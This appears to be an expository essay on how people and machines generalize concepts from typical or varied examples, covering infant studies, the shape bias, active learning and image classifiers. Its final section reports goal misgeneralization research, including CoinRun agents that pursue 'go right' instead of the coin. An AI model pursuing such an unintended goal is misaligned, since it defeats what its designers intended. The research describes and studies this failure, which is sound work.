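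People therefore seem to start by assuming a single cluster and to give up that assumption as evidence against it accumulates. Alternatively, they may remember each measurement only roughly, so that their memories of large and small rectangles overlap in the middle. To check this, Flannagan and colleagues had 16 students learn two categories in turn that looked very different, one of rectangles that varied in size and the other of small coloured blocks that varied in number. Students whose first category had a gap in the middle soon recognised the gap in the second, while those whose first category had a single centre again expected the middle cases to belong. Both groups had seen the same number of examples, so practice alone can't explain the difference, although Flannagan and colleagues admit that imprecise memory might still play some part.

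In the last experiment, learning a lopsided category with only one peak also prepared students to learn a category with a gap. This suggests that the students had stopped relying on the usual shape and begun to keep track of what they saw, rather than learned to expect a particular new shape.

A session of an hour or two was enough to weaken the expectation, so it can't be a fixed limit on what people can represent. But this doesn't show that people learned it, because a built-in starting assumption could be just as easy to override. The students could also have learned it from about twenty years of experience with categories that mostly do have a dense centre. *Are All Data Created Equal?*, from 2014, suggests that people adapt quickly with plain numbers. Participants first saw numbers that were bunched in the middle, bunched at both ends or evenly spread, and halfway through they could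 describe roughly what they had seen. By the end, their judgements had moved towards the even spread of the complete set. Neither study can distinguish a weak innate assumption from a learned one.

Wherever the expectation comes from, it takes a learner only part of the way from typical examples to the general concept. Suppose that dogs vary along one dimension in a bell curve, and that a child sees only those within one standard deviation of the average, which is about two-thirds of all dogs. If the child treats these dogs as a random sample, they will estimate the spread at just over half its true value. A dog two standard deviations from the average, which is unusual but not freakish, will then seem nearly four standard deviations away, and the child may well reject it. A child who realised that adults had left out the odd dogs could correct for this.

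Ram, Grinfeld and Liberman (2024), in *Anticipated variability increases generalization of predictive learning*, found that people generalised more broadly when they expected later cases to differ more from the ones they had learned from. Telling people to expect more variability had this effect, as did leading them to expect to apply what they had learned further in the future. A preference for the general hypothesis could therefore depend partly on what learners think they will use a concept for. Someone who learns "dog" to recognise the neighbours' two collies has less reason to generalise than someone who expects to meet dogs for the rest of their life.

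### What varied examples add

Variety can help even with the simpler task of remembering a new word. In *That's more like it*, Twomey, Ranson and Horst taught two-year-olds names for objects. Some children saw the same object each time they heard a name, while others saw several objects of the same category. Both groups did very well during the initial task, but only the children who had seen several objects remembered the names after a short delay. In a second experiment, all the children saw several objects, but for some the objects were fairly similar and for others they were more varied. Only the children who had seen the similar objects remembered the names.

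Some variety therefore helped, but a narrow range worked better than a broad one. This might be because variety gives children something to compare, while too much makes it hard to see what the objects have in common. However, the experiments tested memory for names, and a child could remember the word "dog" but use it only for ordinary dogs.

Broader variety seems to help over longer periods. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, reviewed research in several fields and repeatedly found that variety makes early learning harder but eventually leads to more general and robust performance. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* (2022) describes this review of more than 150 studies and gives the example of infants who struggle to learn "dog" if they see only Chihuahuas. Chihuahuas aren't typical dogs, though,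 so the example doesn't show what would happen to infants who saw only collies and retrievers.

The institute's account gives three possible reasons why variety helps. A varied sample may show which features are relevant, represent the real world better by including untypical cases, or force learners to reconstruct their memories actively. Only the inclusion of untypical cases directly refutes the narrow hypothesis. Learners can find out which features matter from typical examples alone, as long as the examples vary in other ways. Ten ordinary dogs of ten different colours are good evidence that colour doesn't matter, but they provide little evidence about size. Similarly, Raviv explains in a caption on Newswise that neural networks generalise better if researchers rotate, recolour or partly cover the training pictures, though the networks learn more slowly at first. Her example is a picture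 of a fox, and turning the picture sideways doesn't make the fox less typical.

Part of the benefit may also arise simply because a varied sample is more likely to include something close to the test cases. Gorman and Goldstone (2022) point out in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice* that much of the research has neglected this. A child who has heard someone call a Pekinese a dog will probably recognise the next Pekinese, even without having learned anything general. A fairer test would use a kind of dog that was equally unlike the examples in both samples.

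Clear cases work better when categories overlap, labels are unreliable or training is short, and when few of the later cases will be very unusual. Varied examples work better when learners have time for a slower start and will later face unusual cases. It is hard to be more precise because the studies in Raviv and colleagues' review use "variability" to mean at least four different things, including the number of different examples and the schedule of practice, and nobody had compared them directly. Teachers may also be able to use both kinds of example. Patil and colleagues suggest that it might be best to start with easy examples and gradually move on to harder ones, although they didn't test this.

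### Few labels or many

Machine-learning researchers have to make a similar choice when labels are expensive. In active learning, a program selects examples from a large unlabelled pool for a person to label. Many traditional methods select the examples whose predicted labels are least certain. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) showed that this works well only when the program can get many labels, and that selecting typical examples works better when it can get very few.

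Their explanation uses a simple model in which some cases are easy to learn and others are hard. In one illustration, 80% of cases are easy, and each hard example does only a tenth as much as an easy one to reduce the error in its own region. If a learner has *m* examples in the same proportions as the cases themselves, then

error = 0.8 × exp(−0.8*m*) + 0.2 × exp(−0.1 × 0.2*m*)

where exp(−*x*) falls quickly towards zero as *x* grows. Differentiating each part gives the rate at which extra examples of either sort would reduce the error:

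| Examples so far | Extra easy examples | Extra hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

Easy examples are far more useful than hard ones at the start, but the learner soon has almost nothing left to gain from them. Hard examples become more useful just before the fifth example. Real tasks need many more examples, and Hacohen and colleagues left open how to predict when the switch will happen.

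They turned the idea into a method for choosing pictures, called TypiClust:

1. Train a neural network on unlabelled pictures, so that it gives similar internal descriptions to similar pictures.
2. Use these descriptions to divide the pictures into as many clusters as there are labels available.
3. In each cluster, find the picture whose nearest neighbours are closest to it, and ask a person to label that one.

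Hacohen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. With only ten labels, a network that also learned from the unlabelled pictures reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over choosing the ten pictures at random. When they skipped the clusters and took the most typical pictures overall, they got near-duplicates and poor results. Picking a random or untypical picture from each cluster also worked less well than picking a typical one, so a good small sample had to be both typical and diverse.

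Difficult pictures made poor examples for a network with few labels, even when Hacohen and colleagues identified them using another network trained on all the labels. This suggests that their failure wasn't due only to the first network's inability to identify them. With many labels, however, TypiClust did worse than methods that select uncertain cases.

Later work tested which of the two approaches suited each problem. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) introduced SelectAL, a procedure for deciding whether a given number of labels calls for a low-budget or a high-budget strategy. It gave the same results when the researchers used a different pair of strategies for the test. They also tried a reversed TypiClust, which picks the least typical picture in each cluster. When labels were plentiful, it beat random selection but fell well short of the best methods.

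These results limit the contrast that Giguère and Love drew between people and machines. A machine that uses all its training examples gains little from an idealised sample if the sample is large, but with ten labels it gains a great deal from typical examples. Typical examples help the machine because each label has to apply to as many pictures as possible, whereas idealised samples help people because they recall only a random few of their examples.

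TypiClust also suggests how one typical example could lead to a general concept. The network can extend the label "dog" from one ordinary dog to much odder ones because it has already seen thousands of unlabelled pictures, including pictures of odd dogs, and put many of the dogs close together. How far the label spreads depends on how the network groups the unlabelled pictures, which depends in turn on the biases that its designers gave it. Children, too, see many things that nobody names for them. If they have already grouped odd dogs with ordinary ones by the time they hear "dog", they would have evidence about the odd ones even if the few dogs that adults name are all typical.

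## What infants see and the preference for shape

Fodor assumed that people mostly learn concepts from typical examples, but he had little evidence about what young children see. Researchers have since recorded hundreds of hours of video in homes, using small cameras worn on infants' heads. The recordings suggest that infants see the same few objects over and over, often from odd angles, and that some of these objects are far from typical.

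### A few familiar objects

Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of everything her one-year-old son saw that the family called "duck". As Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) recount in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, three objects dominated the list: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Mervis worried that her son couldn't form a general concept from so few examples.

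Her son's experience seems to have been fairly normal. Ramirez and colleagues studied head-camera images of 14 infants, aged 7 to 11 months, at mealtimes. For eight categories, including cups, spoons, chairs and tables, they counted how often each individual object appeared in each infant's images. On average, a single object accounted for 48% of an infant's views of a category, and the top three accounted for 78%. Tables were the most extreme, with one table making up 75% of the views.

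A single cup can look very different when it is upside down, half hidden or in the dishwasher. Ramirez and colleagues found that images of the same object were often very similar but sometimes very different. They trained computer models on small artificial image sets with a similar mix, and the models could recognise new members of the categories after little training. A learner may therefore get more from repeated views of one object than the small number of objects suggests. But infants who see only a plastic cup with a lid, no matter how many angles they see it from, get no direct evidence that "cup" also covers china cups.

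This changes Fodor's puzzle. He asked why people don't end up with the concept of a stereotypic duck, but a child can learn little about what ducks are typically like from a toy, a soap dish and a sweet dispenser. If the family calls the soap dish a "duck", the child also has evidence that the word doesn't cover only typical ducks. The child could still take "duck" to cover only these three objects and things very like them. It therefore still has to generalize, but from a few familiar objects rather than from a stereotype.

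The mealtime recordings cover only one kind of occasion. The BabyView project, which Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) describe in *The BabyView dataset*, records whatever families are doing at home. By 2025 it had 868 hours of video from 31 children aged between 5 months and 3 years. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus*, took one frame per second, over three million in all, and used an object-detection program to find things whose names children learn early. When they checked 100 frames by hand, about 71% of the program's detections were correct, and it had found about 81% of the objects that people found. A few categories, such as chairs, appeared constantly, but most, such as penguins, were rare.

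A second analysis, *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2026), looked at how the members of each category appeared. Children often saw objects from unusual angles, partly hidden or in very cluttered scenes. Most of the animals they saw were depictions. A drawing of a giraffe may have the typical neck and spots, but it isn't a giraffe, so a child who learns GIRAFFE from picture books is not learning it from typical giraffes in Fodor's sense.

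Yang and colleagues also compared children's views with the clear, well-framed photographs that researchers usually use. They measured how strongly categories such as giraffes and apples clustered into wider groups such as animals and food. The clustering was stronger in the children's views, despite their variety, perhaps partly because apples and other foods turn up in the same kitchens. A child's surroundings may make very broad categories easier to notice than laboratory photographs would suggest.

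### What adults name and describe

Infants see far more objects than they hear named. In *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* (2022), Clerkin and Smith used the same 87 mealtimes, from 67.1 hours of recordings. They chose 40 categories whose names children learn early. On average, an object from a given category was visible in 45% of the mealtimes, but someone said the category's name in only 7%. For the ten categories that infants saw most, the figures were 83% and 8%.

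When someone did name an object, an example was usually in view at some point during the same meal. Clerkin and Smith suggest that infants gradually build up a memory of how cups look, then attach the word "cup" to it after hearing it only a few times. Their recordings show that infants have the opportunity to learn this way, but not that they do. If they do, they group things before they know the names, as TypiClust groups pictures before they are labelled.

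Adults also talk about exceptions. Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020), in *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, studied conversations between 64 children and their parents, recorded every four months from the age of 14 months to nearly five years. They picked out 1,901 pairs of an adjective and a noun, such as "red onion" and "wooden shoe", and asked 444 people to rate how common each was from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). Whatever the child's age, parents mostly used adjectives for features that the thing described usually lacks, though they mentioned typical features somewhat more often when the children were youngest. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world*, a later study of nearly 5,000 pairs, found the same tendency in conversations between adults and in what children say.

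When a parent says "a purple carrot", the child gets evidence that "carrot" covers at least one unusual carrot. A child who understands why people use adjectives could also infer that most carrots aren't purple. The same phrase would then help the child learn both the stereotype and the general concept. This is nearly the opposite of Fodor's picture, in which mothers shield their children from untypical sentences.

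People usually call an orange carrot just "a carrot", so the finding doesn't mean that most of the carrots children hear about are unusual. Only about 18% of the sentences containing the nouns that Bergey and colleagues considered had an adjective. A single odd feature also may not make something a very untypical member of its category, since a wooden shoe is still shaped like a shoe and goes on a foot. Phrases like "wooden shoe" may therefore help children learn that particular features can vary, but few of them will describe anything as unusual as an ostrich is for a bird.

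### How far early words reach

Psychologists can test how infants understand a word by showing them two pictures, naming one, and measuring whether they look at it more than before. Meints, Plunkett and Harris (1999), in *When does an ostrich become a bird?*, did this with typical and atypical pictures of things whose names the infants knew, according to their parents. Twelve-month-olds looked more at typical pictures after hearing the name, but the name had no reliable effect with atypical ones. Children of 18 and 24 months looked more at the named picture whether it was typical or atypical.

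Meints and colleagues concluded that infants first connect a word with typical examples and extend it to others during their second year. They offered two explanations. Infants' categories might not yet include the atypical members, in which case hearing a new word wouldn't be enough for infants to extend it to those members. Or infants might initially apply a word only to things like those they have heard adults name, and those things could be mostly typical. In the second case, an infant who heard someone call an ostrich a "bird" should be able to learn that use of the word too.

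Weaver, Zettersten and Saffran (2024), in *Becoming word meaning experts*, doubt that the earlier results show such a change. At 12 months, Meints and colleagues found a significant effect for typical pictures but not for atypical ones, which doesn't show that the two effects differ significantly. They also didn't find that the difference changed significantly with age.

Weaver and colleagues tested 84 infants between 14 and 18 months old on the words "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish", using three typical and three atypical photographs for each. When an animal was named, the share of time that infants spent looking at it rose by 8.0 percentage points if it was typical and 6.5 points if it was atypical. The infants recognised both kinds reliably, and the difference between them wasn't significant. Parents also judged how typical each animal was of those their infant had seen, and this made no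 detectable difference either. However, a further test couldn't rule out a small but meaningful advantage for typical animals.

Weaver and colleagues think these results mostly support the view that words start out broad and become narrower with experience. Young children also sometimes use words too broadly, for example by calling a goat a "horse". If this view is right, children's early mistake would often be to draw the boundary of a concept too broadly, and experience would have to teach them what to leave out. Fodor asked why children don't stop at typical cases, and this answer would be rather different from the one he expected.

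But the task can't show where an infant thinks a category ends. An infant who hears "bird" while seeing a kingfisher and a sheepdog only has to decide which is more like a bird. Someone with the concept STEREOTYPIC BIRD could do that too, just as the people who classified mammograms could do well with a narrow idea of both categories. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that infants may have needed only to find the better of two candidates. They also cite an earlier experiment in which children of 18 and 24 months saw a typical and an atypical member of the same category together, and preferred to look at the typical one when they heard the category's name. That doesn't show a narrow meaning either, because adults who know that ostriches are birds might do the same.

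### Teaching toddlers to generalize by shape

It is hard to tell where infants' willingness to extend familiar words comes from, because infants have already had a year of experience by the time anyone can test it. Psychologists have made more progress with the related preference for shape, which they have produced in toddlers who didn't have it.

In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children a new wooden object and called it a "dax". As described in Scientific American, they then asked which of seven other objects were daxes. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, or were made of cloth or sponge. Others had the same size and texture but a different shape. Two- and three-year-olds, like adults, extended the name to objects of the same shape even when the size or texture differed. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias. *Examining the robustness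 and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, confirmed the bias, although most of the research was on English-speaking children, according to an earlier version of the analysis.

The shape bias is more specific than the preference Fodor described. A child who calls a large sponge object a "dax" has generalized well beyond the small wooden example, as Fodor would expect. But Fodor's law requires only that people ignore some of the features their examples had in common, and the shape bias also determines which features the child ignores.

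Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object name learning provides on-the-job training for attention*, proposed that children learn the bias from the first names they learn:

1. A child learns that people call particular objects "ball" and others "cup".
2. The child notices that balls are round and that cups are cup-shaped.
3. From several such categories, the child concludes that things with the same name generally have the same shape.
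4. The child can then guess what a new name covers from a single example, and so learns names faster.

To test this, Smith and colleagues taught eight 17-month-olds four invented names in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Each name went with two objects that had the same shape but differed in colour, texture and size. Another eight children had no training. Afterwards, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it, and asked the child to find another among three unfamiliar objects. One matched it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The trained children chose the object with the same shape 88% of the time, compared with 36% for the untrained children. Guessing would give 33%.

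The more important test used new names and new objects. The trained children chose by shape 70% of the time, and the untrained children 34%. So the training had given toddlers a preference that they applied to words they had never heard. Parents reported that the trained children had learned an average of 41 new object names outside the laboratory in eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children. The two groups learned other kinds of words at about the same rate.

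A second experiment, with 24 children, tested which parts of the training mattered. One group was trained much as in the first experiment. Another played with the same pairs of objects without hearing names for them. A third heard names for pairs that matched in colour or in texture. In the table, the first column of figures shows how often children extended a category by the property its training objects shared. The second shows how often they chose by shape when the names and objects were new.

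| Training | Trained categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same shape, with names | 66% | 65% |
| Pairs with the same shape, without names | 62% | 32% |
| Pairs with the same colour or texture, with names | 67% | 34% |

All three groups learned what the training objects had in common, but only the first developed a general preference for shape. Children who played with the objects without hearing names noticed the shapes, yet they didn't expect the next name to go with a shape. They are the best evidence that the first group learned something about names, and not just that shapes are interesting.

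With only eight children in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain. The training categories were also unusually neat, because shape was the only property their members shared. The experiments show that toddlers can acquire the bias from learning a few names, though not that all children normally acquire it this way. *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, by Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, reviews other evidence that they do. The strength of a child's shape bias is more closely related to how many words the child says than to age, and the bias tends to appear around the time the child begins to learn nouns faster.

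### Working out what the next name will cover

Smith and colleagues' third step is an example of what Goodman called an overhypothesis, a belief about what categories in general are like. The model that Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum applied to bags of marbles in 2007 can also learn that things with the same name have the same shape. For each feature, such as shape or colour, it estimates a number α that is low if the members of each category tend to be alike and high if they vary. Once the learner has seen one member of a new category, the probability that the next member has the same shape is

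(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

where β is the share of all objects that have this shape.

Suppose there are ten equally common shapes and ten equally common colours, so β is 0.1. If α is 0.1, the second member has a 92% chance of matching the first. If α is 10, the chance is only 18%. Let the learner begin by considering these two values equally likely for both features, and then learn four names from two objects each, as the toddlers did:

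- The two objects always have the same shape. Each matching pair is about five times as likely if α is low, so after four pairs the odds are about 650 to 1 that members of a category have similar shapes.
- The two objects always have different colours. Each such pair is ten times as likely if α is high, so the odds are 10,000 to 1 that colours vary within a category.

Given a single red dax, this learner assigns a probability of about 92% to another dax having the same shape, and about 18% to it being red. It can make a confident guess from one example because of what it learned about other categories. Kemp and colleagues gave examples like those in the training study to their full model, which considers every possible value of α, and it too learned to prefer shape.

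The calculation also helps explain the group that learned two categories by colour and two by texture. With two matching pairs and two that don't match, the odds are about 4 to 1 that colour varies, and the same for texture, so the learner has no strong expectation about either. It should be even less inclined to choose by shape, because presumably none of the pairs matched in shape. The children chose by shape at about the rate expected by chance, but with eight children this is only weak evidence against the model.

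The model must be able from the start to treat shape and colour as separate features, and to represent the possibility that categories are alike in one but not the other. Smith and colleagues leave open whether children can pick out shape before they learn names, or whether learning names helps them do so.

A child could use the same reasoning to learn from earlier names how broad a category the next name is likely to cover. The mealtime recordings suggest that infants see some less familiar members of most categories. But each one appears rarely, and adults seldom name what infants are looking at, so it isn't clear how soon a child would have enough evidence to learn this.

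### Shape as a clue to kind

Other psychologists think children show a shape bias because they already understand that names stand for kinds of thing, and shape is usually a good clue to an object's kind. A cup needs roughly the right shape to hold a drink, but it can be any colour. If they are right, children should stop relying on shape when they have a better clue.

In *The role of the structure of parts* (2006), even young children extended a new name to objects that worked in the right way and not to those that didn't, although they paid more attention to appearance than adults did. Two-year-olds also extend the name of a solid object by its shape, but the name of a substance like sand by what it is made of. Barner and Snedeker (2006) point out that English-speaking children do this before they have learned the grammatical difference between "a cup" and "some sand". Two-year-olds learning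 Japanese do it too, although Japanese has no nouns that work like "a cup". Neither group can have learned the distinction from grammar.

Kucker and colleagues argue for learning using different evidence from Japanese. Japanese uses different verbs to say that an animal or an object is somewhere, so children constantly hear living things distinguished from non-living ones. When new objects had eyes or other signs of being animals, two-year-olds learning Japanese extended names only to things that matched in both shape and texture. Children learning English relied on shape alone at two and began to consider texture too at about three. A purely built-in understanding of kinds wouldn't obviously produce this difference in timing. Kucker and colleagues conclude that children learn from experience which features matter for which sorts of things.

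These findings are compatible if children start with a rough distinction between objects and substances and learn the rest. The training study can't rule this out, because the toddlers may have already expected names to cover kinds and learned only that shape is a good clue to what a name covers.

The test also had a limitation that matters for Fodor's puzzle. Children had to choose from three objects, none of which was the one the experimenter had just named, so a child who thought "zup" was the name of a single object had no way to show it. The untrained children chose at random, which showed no preference for shape, but they may still have been willing to extend the name to another object. Training can therefore explain why children generalize names by shape and not by colour, but the test does not show whether they also have to learn to generalize names at all.

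### Texture in image classifiers

Programs that recognise objects in photographs can learn to rely on texture more than shape. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. According to the summary by Zaidi and Kar (2024) in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, people relied more on shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually identified the pictures by texture.

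In ordinary photographs, a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a network can label most training examples correctly by using either. Something other than these examples led the networks to rely on texture. Their design didn't fix this reliance, because a network of the same design learned to rely on shape when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on photographs repainted in the styles of various artists. Repainting made texture a poor guide to what was in the picture, much as Smith and colleagues made colour and texture poor guides to the names they taught.

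The result also depends on the test. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, note that Geirhos and colleagues asked networks to classify familiar kinds of objects, whereas psychologists usually teach children a new name for a new object and ask them to find another object with that name. When Tartaglini and colleagues tested networks in a way closer to the experiments with children, the networks preferred shape. So the reported difference between children and networks came partly from the use of different tasks.

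By 2024, researchers had found that newer models, trained on both images and text, had moved closer to the human preference for shape, and that the wording of a request could influence which feature these models used. But in 2026, Baker, Cutler and colleagues, in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, still described neural networks as more biased towards texture than people are. They also pointed out that many tests cover only an object's outline, although people also get information about shape from shading and from lines inside the outline.

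*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* describes models trained on videos of objects, presented in a way that imitated how infants' vision develops. These models became better at recognising objects under difficult conditions. Models that went through this stage before standard training also did better than models with only standard training, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images.

A preference for shape doesn't by itself make a network generalize well. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 models, trained on ImageNet by different methods, on ordinary pictures, damaged pictures, unfamiliar styles and pictures altered to fool the models. Neither shape bias nor the other biases they measured reliably predicted how well a model did across all these tests. A network can therefore classify a picture by the cat's shape rather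 than the elephant's skin, as a person would, and still fail on other pictures that people find easy.

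## CoinRun, an agent that learned the typical case

A program that plays a video game has to learn what to aim for, whereas an image classifier only has to identify what is in a picture. Typical examples can be ambiguous about the goal too. The best-known case involves CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play CoinRun. In reinforcement learning, a program called an "agent" learns by trying different actions rather than being shown what to do. It sometimes receives a number called a reward, and training changes its weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. In CoinRun, the agent got a reward of 10 for touching the coin and none for anything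 else. A computer generated levels with varied layouts, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

The trained agents were good at reaching the end of these levels. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

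In this sample, every coin was in the typical place. "Reach the coin" and "go right" fitted all the training levels equally well, and the agents learned "go right", which works only when the coin is in its usual place. Fodor's law says that minds like ours learn the general concept from typical examples, but these agents did not learn it.

This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) contrast it with losing the skills. Their example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that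 bot and scored worse than if it had done nothing, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

Langosco and colleagues define a "goal" by comparing two explanations of the agent's route: that it was heading for some destination, or that it was following an arbitrary set of responses. Under this definition, the agent doesn't have to want or represent its goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that the agent was heading for a destination when its route led reliably to the target's old location, but only 7% when its route got stuck after a change of starting point.

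### Going right or going to the wall

An agent that runs to the end of the level might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it seems to have learned to go right.

The system also had a second part, the critic, which predicted how much reward was coming. Training used these predictions to judge the actions of the first part, the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The predictions were much higher near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the actor ran through the permeable wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, not beyond it. So the critic had learned to value the place where the coin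 used to be, while the actor had learned a direction. Ahuja and colleagues similarly found that different parts of one transformer followed different grammatical rules. A single learner may therefore adopt more than one hypothesis.

The coin did have some effect on the actor. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident, and the real agents touched it slightly more often than that.

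### Is the coin the more general goal?

Neither "reach the coin" nor "go right" includes the other, although the first sounds like the general hypothesis and the second like the narrow one. An agent can go right in any level, even one without a coin. DOG, by contrast, includes STEREOTYPIC DOG, because all typical dogs are dogs. The two goals are more like the two rules for English questions, which both apply to every sentence and give the same result for simple ones. A truly narrow hypothesis would be something like "reach a coin at the right-hand end", which wouldn't specify what the agent should do when the coin was elsewhere.

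The coin is the correct goal because the designers made the reward depend on it. The agent couldn't discover this, since touching the coin and reaching the end always happened together in training. A person would probably guess correctly after a few levels, but only because people know that games usually award points for coins and not for walls. Similarly, in Keil and Wilson's example, people dismiss the blackness of tyres because they know what tyres are for. If the designers had meant to build a racing game, with the coin as a decoration on the finishing line, an agent that ran past a misplaced coin would have learned the correct goal.

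A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the same thing with color and shape instead of position. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things. Toddlers with a shape bias would presumably choose the red line if they had heard a name for the yellow one. The agent's choice is more like the texture bias of some image classifiers.

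A learner can also generalize well to some new cases and badly to others. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early language model, ten examples of a dialogue about arithmetic. Each included an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6, and the model had to ask the user for both values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were no unknowns, it asked questions like "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with both "ask for whatever you don't know" and "always ask something first".

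### Why networks favour easy patterns

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained from different random starts, which suggests that the cause is an inductive bias rather than chance. They give two reasons why an unintended goal might be easier to learn than the intended one.

One reason is that it may give more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was nearly always worth looking for another key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

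The other reason is that the unintended goal may depend on simpler features. Neural networks tend to favour simple patterns over complex ones that fit equally well, a tendency researchers call "simplicity bias". *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, by Chris Mingard and colleagues (2023), names this bias after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes this preference as present even before training, as it was in Goldblum and colleagues' language models. The usual explanation is that many more settings of the weights produce simple behaviour than complex behaviour. Suppose a network has 20 weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative. A pattern of behaviour that needs 5 particular weights to have the right sign will appear in 1 of every 2⁵, or 32, random networks, while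 a pattern that needs 15 will appear in 1 of every 32,768. If training finds each pattern roughly in proportion to how common it is, it will find the first about a thousand times as often, even if both fit the examples perfectly.

The form this preference takes depends on the network's components. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises research that traces it partly to ReLU, a common operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The order in which networks learn may also contribute. Transformers, for example, typically learn patterns that involve few parts of the input before patterns that involve many. But *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which reports this finding, describes simplicity bias as "still not fully explained".

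Researchers measure simplicity in different ways. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias* lists several earlier measures, including how few dimensions of the input the network depends on, how straight the boundary between its categories is, and how much more accurate it is with a superficial cue than with a dependable one. The paper proposes a measure based on frequency, roughly how rapidly the output fluctuates as the input changes. A network could be simple by one measure and less simple by another.

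Katherine Hermann and colleagues distinguish between a cue's *predictivity* and its *availability*. As *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) explains, predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Networks respond to both, and sometimes rely on an easy cue even when a harder one is more predictive. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin and the right-hand end were equally predictive, so availability could have determined which one the agent learned to follow. Going right is probably easier to learn than going to the coin, because both rules require the agent to handle obstacles, but only the second also requires it to recognise a coin.

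This explanation is plausible, but Langosco and colleagues didn't measure how simple each rule was for their network. If the agent had gone for the coin, someone could have explained that by saying a coin is a simple visual cue. Simplicity explains the agent's behavior only if it predicts that behavior in advance.

### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and doing it in more levels improved their behaviour further.

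*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why a few exceptions could matter so much. It treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data, which consists of a rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. A more complex rule is worthwhile only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first. On partly artificial data, neural networks moved from simple to complex features in the way this theory predicts.

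Suppose that in CoinRun, "the reward is at the coin" takes 100 more bits to describe than "the reward is at the right-hand end". The simpler rule fails on levels where the coin has been moved, so it has to come with a list of those levels. If they make up a share *q* of all levels, the list takes about −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits per level.

| Levels with a moved coin | Cost of exceptions, per level | Levels needed to favour the coin rule |
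|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | about 8,800 |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | about 710 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | about 210 |

The figure of 100 bits is made up, but the first row doesn't depend on it. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right. By this reasoning, a billion such levels would have worked no better, because the simpler rule predicts everything in them.

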